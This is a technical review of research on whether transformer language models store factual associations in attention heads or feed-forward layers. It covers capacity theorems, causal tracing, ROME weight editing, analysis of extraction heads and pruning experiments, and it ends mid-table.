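With high probability, the matrix can recall all *N* facts perfectly if $d^2$ is at least *N* times a power of log *N*. The logarithm appears because more facts create more chances for a rare mistake. If the cues are exactly at right angles to each other, the matrix can hold only *d* facts. Training can find this kind of memory easily. Nichani and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the sum of outer products.

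These capacity estimates assume that no two cues share an answer. If *n* facts share an answer, as with cities in Asia, their small overlaps all add to that answer's score, and the typical error grows to about $\sqrt{n/d}$. With a width *d* of 1,000 and 1,000 cities in Asia, the error is about as large as the score of a right answer. In the worst case, the capacity falls back to about *d*.

A head's output-value matrix $W_VW_O$ is *d* by *d*, but its rank is at most the head width $d_h$. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix of this rank can store close to $d\,d_h$ facts, again up to logarithmic factors. This is proportional to the number of value and output parameters in the head, $2d\,d_h$. In Qwen3-14B, $d\,d_h$ is about 655,000 for each head, though the logarithmic factors would reduce the number of facts considerably.

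Suppose an attention head stores capitals in this way, and the model is processing "The capital of France is". If the head at "is" places all its attention on "France", it adds the vector for "Paris" to the residual stream there, without using a feed-forward layer.

But "France" is also the cue in "The currency of France is". A head that only reads "France" would write the same vector in both sentences, so the model needs some way to use the word "capital" too.

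### Storing the same facts in attention or in a feed-forward layer

Nichani and colleagues solve this problem for a transformer with a single block. They take *S* subjects and *R* relations, such as "capital" and "currency", and assign an answer to each subject-relation pair. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation in random positions among meaningless tokens, followed by a marker where the model has to answer. Every token has a fixed random vector. Each relation has at most *D* possible answers, and no answer belongs to two relations.

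They prove that the block can answer every prompt correctly under either of these sets of conditions, where ≳ means "at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors":

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attention only:}\quad & d\gtrsim\max(R,D),\quad Hd_h\gtrsim S+R\\
\text{with a feed-forward layer:}\quad & md\gtrsim SR,\quad m\gtrsim C,\quad Hd_h\gtrsim S+R
\end{aligned}$$

Here *H* is the number of heads, *m* is the number of feed-forward neurons, and *C* is the largest number of facts that share an answer. The block has $4Hd\,d_h$ attention parameters and $2md$ feed-forward parameters. There are *SR* facts. Perfect recall is possible if either the attention parameters or the feed-forward parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

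In the attention-only version, each head attends only to its own group of subjects and relations. Its output-value matrix maps each token in the group to the sum of every answer that fits it. For example, "France" maps to Paris + French + euro, and "capital" maps to Paris + Tokyo + Cairo + Lima. When the layer adds the two sums, Paris counts twice and every other answer once, so retrieving the fact requires both words. The width *d* must be large enough to keep the answers in each sum distinguishable, which is why it depends on *R* and *D*.

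In the version with a feed-forward layer, the heads attend to the same two tokens but copy their vectors unchanged. The feed-forward layer receives the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital" and maps it to "Paris", so all the facts are in the feed-forward weights.

As in the toy language of four capitals, removing attention makes recall fail no matter where the facts are stored. Removing the feed-forward layer distinguishes the two versions, because it doesn't affect recall in the one that stores facts only in attention.

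Damage to attention can also spoil recall from an intact feed-forward layer without blocking it entirely. *MLPs are Hebbians* shows that a feed-forward layer can store *F* facts in a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*, but only if the noise in what attention delivers stays below a certain level. (*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves this for a type of feed-forward layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input.)

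#### Trading one kind of parameter for the other

Nichani and colleagues then trained small one-block models to see if ordinary training finds such solutions. For each of many model shapes, they searched for the largest set of facts the model could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total parameter count, whatever the model's shape.

They also used a fixed set of 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation) and varied the sizes of the two layers. Models with fewer feed-forward parameters still reached nearly 100% if they had enough extra attention parameters, and vice versa. But the attention layer needed a minimum size, because its heads still had to pick out the subject and the relation from the noise.

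A simplified attention-only model learned facts in stages. The facts covered 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss began near ln 32 = 3.5 nats, as expected from guessing evenly among all 32 answers, then stayed at ln 8 = 2.1 nats for a time before falling to zero. During that plateau, the model had learned which answers go with a relation such as "capital" but not which country has which capital.

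#### Whether feed-forward layers are more efficient

The theorems of Nichani and colleagues only partly support the claim, repeated by Ai and colleagues, that feed-forward layers store facts more efficiently than attention heads. Storing facts in either takes about as many parameters as there are facts when relations have few possible answers (*D* no larger than *R*) and there are at least as many subjects as relations.

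Storing facts in attention weights can take many more parameters than storing them in feed-forward layers when relations have many possible answers. Suppose there are 10,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 possible answers for each relation, which makes 100,000 facts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attention-only conditions require about 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million parameters, while the feed-forward condition requires about 100,000. These sizes are enough for one particular construction to work, but there is no proof here that attention needs 10 million parameters, and another construction might need far fewer. The paper's lower bound applies to the total number of bits in the model and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of layer.

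Feed-forward storage can be wasteful too. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build a memory for a proof, using vectors at exact right angles and three neurons for every combination of a subject and an answer. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, it needs three million neurons. They point out that vectors at nearly right angles would bring the number of parameters close to the number of facts.

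### Other estimates of what attention can hold

Two earlier lines of work count arbitrary examples instead of facts built from a subject and a relation. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, prove that one attention layer can memorise at least

$$H\big(\min(n,d_h)-1\big)+1$$

examples, each with a context of *n* tokens and any label. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small (12 heads of width 64) and a context of 100 tokens, this is 12 × 63 + 1 = 757.

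In the proof, each added head handles a new set of examples, and its query and key matrices make its outputs on those examples linearly independent. Once the combined outputs for all the examples are independent, solving a set of linear equations gives value and output matrices that map them to any labels. The theorem requires the context to be shorter than the width *d*, the token vectors in each context to be linearly independent, and every set of *n* query vectors to be linearly independent. Mahdavi and colleagues checked these conditions mainly on image models. Language models often process texts far longer than their width, which violates the first condition.

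Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, remove the limit on length and raise the guarantee to $Hd_h+d$ associations, or 1,536 for the dimensions of GPT-2 small. Their proof assumes the token and position vectors can be chosen freely, and it uses real numbers with no algebraic relation to one another, which a computer can only approximate. The guarantee is also low. When the three researchers trained attention-only models on all 2,500 pairs from a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with one correct next token for each pair, capacity grew much faster with head width than the formula implies.

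Dana and colleagues also compared an attention-only model with a model that had one attention head, a feed-forward layer and the same number of parameters. The attention-only model memorised more. They attribute this to feed-forward layers being harder to train and still conclude that feed-forward layers have the greater capacity, which may be true but is not what they observed in this comparison.

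#### Six facts with equal attention

The role of the output-value matrix is easiest to see in an example from Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. One head has to complete sentences such as "Astrid born-in", and it always divides its attention equally between the two tokens. Its output-value matrix, written here as the scores each token gives to the two countries, is

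| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born-in | 0 | 2 |
| lives-in | 2 | 0 |

For "Bernard lives-in", the head averages (0, 4) and (2, 0) to get (1, 2), so it outputs Singapore. For "Astrid lives-in", it gets (1, 0) and outputs Malaysia. All six outputs are correct. The query and key matrices contribute nothing, since the attention weights would be the same if both were zero.

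Equal attention can't handle every set of facts. Suppose a fourth person was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. Changing "born-in" to "lives-in" must then move the answer towards Malaysia for Astrid but towards Singapore for the fourth person, which a fixed average can't do. Two heads could do it if one attended to the name only when the relation was "born-in" and the other only when it was "lives-in". The query and key matrices would then help recall by determining which output-value matrix is used, but the countries would still come from the output-value matrices.

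Wong measures the size of a database by the rank of a three-dimensional table with a 1 for every true combination of subject, relation and object. The rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the table, so it is low when facts repeat each other. Adding the two countries' currencies to the six facts above gives eight facts with a rank of 5. Wong defines a similar table for an attention layer and expects its rank to be at least $d+Hd_{vo}$, where $d_{vo}$ is the width of the output-value matrices. The layer should be able to store any database whose rank is no higher than this.

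This estimate assumes two-token prompts and a single layer without normalisation, position information or feed-forward layers. It also assumes the layer must reproduce the table exactly. A model that only has to give the right answer the highest score can do much better. For example, any number of answers can be placed around a circle, with each cue at the same position as its answer. Every cue then scores highest with its own answer, although the table of scores has a rank of only 2.

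Wong trained tiny attention layers on random databases of up to 200 facts. Layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank of about 80 if the right answer only had to be the most probable one. If the layers had to give it a probability of at least 0.95, they could memorise only databases with one to two times their own rank. Widening the output-value matrices raised accuracy more than widening the query and key matrices by the same amount, as the theory predicts.

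#### Facts in the embeddings

All the facts in the theorems of Nichani and colleagues have to go into the attention or feed-forward matrices, because the token vectors are random and fixed. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn those vectors as well. The vector for a subject can then contain its answers from the start, with one part for its birthplace, another for its job, and so on. For *N* subjects and *R* relations, a width of only

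$$d=6R\log N+1$$

is enough. A small feed-forward layer uses the relation to select the right part. Alternatively, *R* attention heads can do this with no feed-forward layer and a slightly larger *d*.

In this arrangement, neither kind of layer stores any facts. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in trained models by freezing the feed-forward layer and changing the subject vectors to represent new facts, which the models then recalled with no further training. If attention heads select which fact to recall, removing the head for birthplaces would stop the model from recalling any birthplace, even though all of them would still be stored.

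Large models probably can't store most facts in their embeddings, because many names are split into several tokens that also appear in other names. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a vector of this kind might instead form in the middle layers, after the model has combined the tokens of a name.

### Training without feed-forward layers

Theorems show what suitable weights could do, and tiny models learn at most a few thousand facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested storage at a much larger scale, with biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, in sentences that vary between copies. The values are random, so a model can't guess them from general knowledge.

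This makes it possible to count what the model has learned in bits. There are 160 million possible names, and the attributes of one person have $S_0$ possible combinations, which is about 47.6 bits of information. If $p_1$ is the model's total loss on a name and $p_2$ its total loss on that person's attributes, both in nats, a model with *P* parameters trained on *N* people has a capacity ratio of

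$$\frac{1}{P}\left(N\log_2\frac{1.6\times10^8}{e^{p_1}}+N\log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

bits per parameter. The loss on the ordinary words of the sentences doesn't count. A model that knows a million people perfectly has stored about 55 million bits, 7.3 for each name and 47.6 for each set of attributes.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models on each fact 1,000 times, and the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at almost every size and depth. (Their versions represent position differently from the original GPT-2 and use no dropout.) When they removed all the feed-forward layers before training, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter. They conclude that attention layers can store knowledge too, "contrary to conventional beliefs."

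Most of the facts in these models must have been in the attention weights, because the models had no feed-forward layers and the facts can't have been mainly in the embeddings. Each name combines one of 400 first names, one of 400 middle names and one of 1,000 surnames, so the names of millions of people are made from the same small set of tokens. No single token's vector can contain the birth date of everyone whose name includes it.

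The result concerns bits stored per parameter. Removing a model's feed-forward layers still lowers the total amount it can store, because it then has far fewer parameters unless it is made wider or deeper.

When the models saw each fact only 100 times, the two kinds of layer no longer stored facts equally well. The standard GPT-2 then stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing all its feed-forward layers cut this by a factor of more than 1.5. Shrinking those layers to a quarter of their usual size made almost no difference. Feed-forward layers may therefore matter more for rarer facts, or at least make them faster to learn. Dana and colleagues found the reverse in their much smaller models, where attention learned faster.

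The design of the feed-forward layer also affects how much a model stores. When models saw each fact 100 times in training, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much per parameter as the LLaMA and Mistral designs. The gap came mainly from the gated feed-forward layers in LLaMA and Mistral, which Allen-Zhu and Li describe as less stable in training. Differences of this size can come from how easily a layer trains, even if its eventual capacity is the same.

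### Training with frozen parts

Researchers can leave part of a model at its random starting values and train everything else, instead of removing that part before training. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard model with three partly frozen ones. In one, the feed-forward layers stayed random, and in another, the query and key matrices did. In the third, called MixiT, a fixed random pattern replaced the attention weights, so each position always mixed in information from the same earlier positions, regardless of the text.

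The memory test had 262,144 random pairs, each with one of 512 possible answers, so each answer carried 9 bits of information. The models were small enough for the differences to be visible.

| Model | Trainable parameters | Pairs recalled | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Random queries and keys | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
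| Random feed-forward layers | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

(The paper's text attributes the 1.13 to the model with random queries and keys, but the arithmetic agrees with the table.)

Freezing the feed-forward layers lowered recall the most, but some loss was unavoidable because it also removed half of the trainable parameters. At 2.98 bits per parameter, the remaining 394,880 parameters could have stored about half of the pairs, but the model recalled only 19%. Freezing the queries and keys removed just 8% of the trainable parameters. At the same rate, that would have lowered recall to about 91%, but it fell to 69%. Both parts therefore contributed more to recall than their share of the parameters would predict. The true gaps could be larger, because the standard model recalled every pair and might have been able to store more.

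Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers are the main store and that attention works with them. This is reasonable for the whole set-up, but the test provides little evidence about output-value matrices, because the value matrices stayed trainable in all four models. The models with random queries and keys could still use them as associative memories. The 19% isn't a clean measure of storage in attention either, because the parameter counts fit a two-layer model of width 128 with 1,024 tokens. In such a model, about two thirds of the 394,880 trainable parameters would belong to the token vectors at the input and output.

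The same models show that a design can have much higher perplexity, and be much worse at looking things up in the prompt, while storing almost as many facts. MixiT recalled 67% of the pairs, and the model with random queries and keys recalled 69%. But when Dong and colleagues trained both designs on Wikipedia text, MixiT's perplexity was 41.7 and the other's was 21.5, compared with 16.1 for the standard design. MixiT also found the right item in a list in the prompt only 11% of the time, compared with 97% for the other model. With random queries and keys, the attention weights still depend on the text, and the rest of the model can learn to use them, whereas MixiT's attention weights are the same for every text.

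### What small models leave open

These experiments show that attention can store facts when a model uses it for little else. A large language model also needs attention to copy names, follow grammar and find earlier passages, and those jobs compete for the same parameters. Extra text in the training data can also change the results. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of biographies and showed the models each useful fact 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before every useful passage reduced the drop to a factor of 2. The figure of 2 bits per parameter, measured on biographies alone, is therefore a poor guide to how much a given layer of Qwen or LLaMA holds.

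Real facts also follow patterns that random ones lack. For example, a person's native language is easy to guess from their birthplace. A model can therefore store many real facts as general patterns, using less capacity, and attention and feed-forward layers may not be equally good at this. Most of the theorems cover a single block, but a large model might combine parts of an answer from different layers. Researchers have found heads in trained models that map subjects to their attributes, but the existence of these heads doesn't show what share of a model's facts they hold.

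A model with both attention and feed-forward layers can store the same facts in either, and it isn't obvious which it will use. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests this directly. The researchers built a feed-forward layer that contained a set of facts, put it in a transformer and trained the transformer to answer questions about them. They then swapped in a feed-forward layer with different facts. If the answers changed to match, the model was reading the facts from the feed-forward layer. If not, it had memorised the old facts in its attention weights.

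Four changes together were enough to make the model read from the feed-forward layer: using the same token vectors in both parts, removing the residual connections, freezing the normalisation before the feed-forward layer, and fixing the value and output matrices so that attention could only copy. Ordinary language models keep their residual connections and train their value and output matrices freely, so nothing in their design forces them to keep facts out of attention.

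## Where trained models keep facts

Small models can store facts in either kind of layer, so only experiments on trained language models can show which kind those models use. Many follow a single fact through the model, for example that the Space Needle tower is in Seattle.

### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

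1. In the clean run, they give the model the normal prompt. They record every layer's output at every position, along with the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here the name of the tower. The rest of the prompt stays the same, but "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but replace one output, at one layer and one position, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that output carried information the answer depends on.

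The result can be expressed as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a trace of a similar prompt, in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one output raised it to a hypothetical 0.5, that would recover 54% of the lost probability.

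Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream vector at the last token of the name, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. They then restored the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately, several neighbouring layers at a time because a single layer adds little. At the last subject token, feed-forward layers brought back up to 6.6 points and attention layers only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

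"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject when they process the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any given fact equally well.

Causal tracing locates information in a model's activations, though, not in its weights. A feed-forward output that restores the answer "Seattle" might already contain the city, or it might contain only a clearer description of the tower that later layers need before they can supply the city.

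### Severing attention at the subject

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a follow-up study of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that restoring the earliest attention layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect. They suspected that these layers join the pieces of a name such as "Space Needle", and ran another test to see if attention also helped recall the facts.

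The researchers again restored the residual stream vector at the last subject token to its value from the clean run, but held every attention output at that position to its value from the corrupted run. This barely changed how well the model recovered the correct answer. When they held the feed-forward outputs there to their corrupted values instead, restoring an early layer helped much less. The difference shrank after layer 8, which suggests that the feed-forward layers up to about that depth do most of the recall.

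This test can miss part of what attention does. The restored run repairs only the last subject token, leaving the rest of the name noisy. Attention at "Needle" would therefore collect mostly noise from "Space" even if left intact, so severing it shows little about how attention combines the tokens of a name. The test is better evidence against the idea that heads read the vector at "Needle" and write facts about the tower back to the same position. It doesn't cover heads at the end of the prompt.

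The same limitation may explain why Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention helped greatly in models based on Qwen, but severing it hardly mattered. An attention output from the clean run contains information about the whole name, so restoring it should help. Severing attention in the third run removes an output that was already mostly noise. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared when they severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated.

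| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the two Qwen-based models depend on feed-forward layers at the subject about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues still conclude that the Qwen-based models store many facts in early attention, because zeroing five of those layers greatly reduced how many of the model's 50 most likely next words were related to the subject. But this number would also fall if the model could no longer recognise the subject's name.

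The results for 13 more models make it harder to defend a simple division by model family. In the other Qwen models, tracing pointed to both early attention and early feed-forward layers. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, tracing pointed to feed-forward layers, but zeroing early attention did the clearest damage.

Park and Jo (2026) found a similar result for larger models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They traced facts in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in LLaDA and Dream, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. In all four models, early to middle feed-forward layers had the main effect at the subject, and attention dominated near the answer. Qwen and Dream, whose training started from Qwen's weights, also showed a smaller effect from early attention.

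The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream had weaker and more spread-out peaks than the two ordinary models, even for facts that both kinds recalled with similar confidence. Park and Jo take this to mean that recall is more distributed in diffusion models.

An overview, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), still places factual recall mainly in the feed-forward layers.

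### Rewriting a fact in a feed-forward layer

In the key-value account, each feed-forward neuron is a separate small memory. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ as one associative memory. Its cue is the list of all the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, and it returns the layer's output vector.

To test this idea, they tried to change individual facts with a method called ROME. Suppose they want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. They first average the neurons' activations over several texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives the cue $n_*$. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the tower as little as possible. Finally, they change the matrix to

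$$\hat W_{\text{out}}=W_{\text{out}}+\frac{C^{-1}n_*^{\top}\,(v_*-n_*W_{\text{out}})}{n_*C^{-1}n_*^{\top}}$$

where $C$ is the average of $n^{\top}n$ over Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by $n_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other cue $n$, the layer's output moves by

$$\frac{n\,C^{-1}n_*^{\top}}{n_*C^{-1}n_*^{\top}}\,(v_*-n_*W_{\text{out}})$$

If this fraction is 0.02 for the Eiffel Tower (an invented number), the Eiffel Tower output changes by only 2% as much as the Space Needle output.

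After such an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new false answer was more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

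Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, where tracing had also shown the strongest effect. In the follow-up, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts at once by spreading edits over six feed-forward layers of GPT-J, and the model recalled 96.7% of them. Edits to attention layers worked considerably worse. These results look like strong evidence that the model stores facts in its feed-forward layers.

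#### Do successful edits show where a fact was?

Hase and colleagues compared the results of tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but they also worked on the many facts that tracing placed elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

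These numbers are less conclusive than they seem because the edits nearly always worked. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. There was almost no variation within a layer for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the others.

Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to produce the true answer anyway. Tracing results were now related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where models store facts, but not a guide to which layer to edit.

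The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Tracing tests which outputs carry the original fact. An edit only has to write something strong enough to override that fact before later attention reads the subject's position. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at layer 6 could override a fact stored at layer 17. In Park and Jo's diffusion models, the best layers to edit overlapped with those identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose edit layers by trying them out.

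*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes a stronger objection, concluding that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. Wang and Veitch worked out how to find the best possible edit at any chosen place in a model's internal representations. In their example, the best edits at random places changed the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

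Meng and colleagues edited model weights using a method called ROME. Their edits show that a middle feed-forward layer can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that the original fact was stored there. Their poor results from editing attention could also mean only that the editing method is badly suited to attention weights.

### Heads with facts in their weights

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after the model has processed a prompt's subject. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

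In the first experiment, stopping the last position from attending to the subject in several neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% when those layers were in the middle or upper part of the model. The intervention deleted no weights.

When researchers converted the vector at the last subject token into word predictions, many of the most likely words were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The researchers took the top 50 words for each subject and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Zeroing ten consecutive feed-forward layers early in GPT-2 XL reduced this count by about 88%, but zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with the 2022 account, in which feed-forward layers supply facts about the subject.

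Attention at the last position then has to select the one fact needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues converted each attention layer's output at that position into words and checked whether the top word was the model's final answer, a match they call an extraction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer produced an extraction for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

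If the heads only copied the strongest word from the subject's position, the answer should already rank first there. Its average rank was about 1,000th, which is still around the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The feed-forward layers may have put "Apple" there along with hundreds of other words, and the heads may have selected it.

#### Reading a head's output-value matrix

To check whether the heads' own weights contain the answers, Geva and colleagues translated each output-value matrix into a table of tokens. If each row of $E$ is the embedding of one token, the table is

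$$G=E\,W_VW_O\,E^{\top}$$

The entry in row *t* and column *u* is how much the head raises the score of token *u* when it attends to the plain embedding of token *t*. For a prompt about the Space Needle, researchers would look up the row for each token in the name and list the tokens with the ten highest entries. If "Seattle" was among them, they would count the link between the Space Needle and Seattle as present in the head's weights.

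An attention head held the relevant link for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and the heads that appeared most often each held hundreds of links.

As Geva and colleagues acknowledge, the table only approximates what a head does. A head in layer 30 receives a vector that 29 earlier blocks have changed, not the plain embedding of "Needle". The table could therefore contain links the model never uses and miss others it does use. It also misses facts that depend on the whole name, because neither "Space" nor "Needle" points to Seattle by itself.

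The percentages are shares of the extractions, which exclude every prompt where no attention output ranked the answer first, so they don't measure what fraction of all facts GPT-2 XL keeps in attention. But they are the most direct evidence that ordinary trained models, which also have feed-forward layers, keep some factual links in attention weights.

### Heads for the subject and heads for the relation

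Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the heads at the last position more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. One of their prompts was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its effect on an answer *a* between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"). Apart from normalisation, the effect from a group of positions *P* is

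$$D_P(a)=\sum_{j\in P}a_{\text{end},j}\;x_jW_VW_O\,u_a$$

where $a_{\text{end},j}$ is the attention weight from the last position to position *j*, and $u_a$ is the vector that converts the stream into a score for *a*. If a head's average effect from the subject is more than ten times its effect from the relation, they call it a subject head. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and they call all the others mixed heads.

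Subject heads write facts about the subject whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a long list of countries, and the list hardly depends on the subject. Mixed heads do both. Feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one.

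The correct answer wins because it gets support from all of these sources. The scores below are invented.

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Removing the subject heads would leave Italy and Spain tied at 2.5. Removing the relation heads would cut Italy's lead over the next answer from 2.0 to 1.0, although those heads don't store which country the Colosseum is in. Without the relation heads, the model would do worse on every question about countries, even though it wouldn't have lost any of its links between landmarks and countries.

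A relation head stores which words are countries. Similarly, in the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues, the word "capital" adds every capital city at once. Subject heads are harder to interpret because they read the vector at the end of the subject's name, where feed-forward layers have already added many facts. An output such as "basketball" could therefore come from the head's weights or from an earlier feed-forward layer.

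Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small set of prompts by hand. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but early results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

### Pruning tests of factual recall

Pruning can test the role of each kind of layer more directly if researchers measure recall of facts instead of perplexity. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compares trivia questions with tasks that a model can solve from the prompt alone. In one such task, the prompt gives 32 lists of four numbers, each labeled according to a hidden rule, and the model has to label a new list.

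Researchers pruned individual weights throughout four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They could remove about 30% of the weights before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than 5% of its original value. They could remove 50% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and 60% for a labelling task. Recalling facts therefore seems to need more of a model's weights than using information from the prompt.

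In an experiment on LLaMA-13B, removing 60% of only the feed-forward weights reduced trivia accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of only the attention weights. On a labelling task, the two cuts reduced performance by about the same amount.

We would expect this pattern if feed-forward layers held most of the facts, but the comparison has two weaknesses. LLaMA-13B has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the feed-forward cut removed about twice as many. The labelling task can't fully correct for this imbalance, because the four models had lost only about 5% of their accuracy on it when 60% of all their weights were gone. Pruning just one kind of layer by 60% therefore left little room for a difference between the two cuts.

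Song and colleagues removed layers one at a time from the newer Llama-3.1-8B and asked it elementary science questions, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. Removing a layer did less harm when the prompt included the evidence, especially for middle and late layers. But removing one of the first few layers also lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 on a task that only required looking up a pair in the prompt, so early layers are essential even when the answer doesn't depend on stored facts. The experiment didn't separate attention from feed-forward layers.

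#### The opposite ranking in another study

*The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Jin and colleagues. In Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B, two models based on LLaMA, removing 30 to 50% of the attention weights did more damage than removing the same share of the feed-forward weights. In BERT and similar models that fill in masked words, pruning feed-forward layers did more damage.

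Namburi and colleagues gave the two groups of models different tests, however. The masked-word models had to complete statements such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", which tests factual recall. Vicuna and WizardLM answered questions from BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande, which mostly test reading and common sense. The result for Vicuna and WizardLM is therefore not evidence about where they store facts, although Namburi and colleagues describe all of these as tests of knowledge stored in the weights.

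The comparison within BERT also has a flaw. In BERT-base, attention's query, key and value matrices have about 21 million parameters, and its output matrices add about 7 million. Namburi and colleagues list 21 million for attention and 64 million for feed-forward layers, so they apparently counted the output matrices as feed-forward. That would have put each output matrix in a different group from the value matrix it works with.

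They also rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, with and without pruning first. The next table gives the percentage of facts that each of four masked-word models completed correctly on T-REx, the largest of the four sets of statements.

| Model | Intact | Attention rounded | Feed-forward rounded | Attention 40% pruned, rounded | Feed-forward 40% pruned, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.3 | 29.9 | 16.6 | 29.2 | 14.6 |
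| BERT-large | 30.5 | 30.5 | 4.6 | 29.2 | 6.7 |
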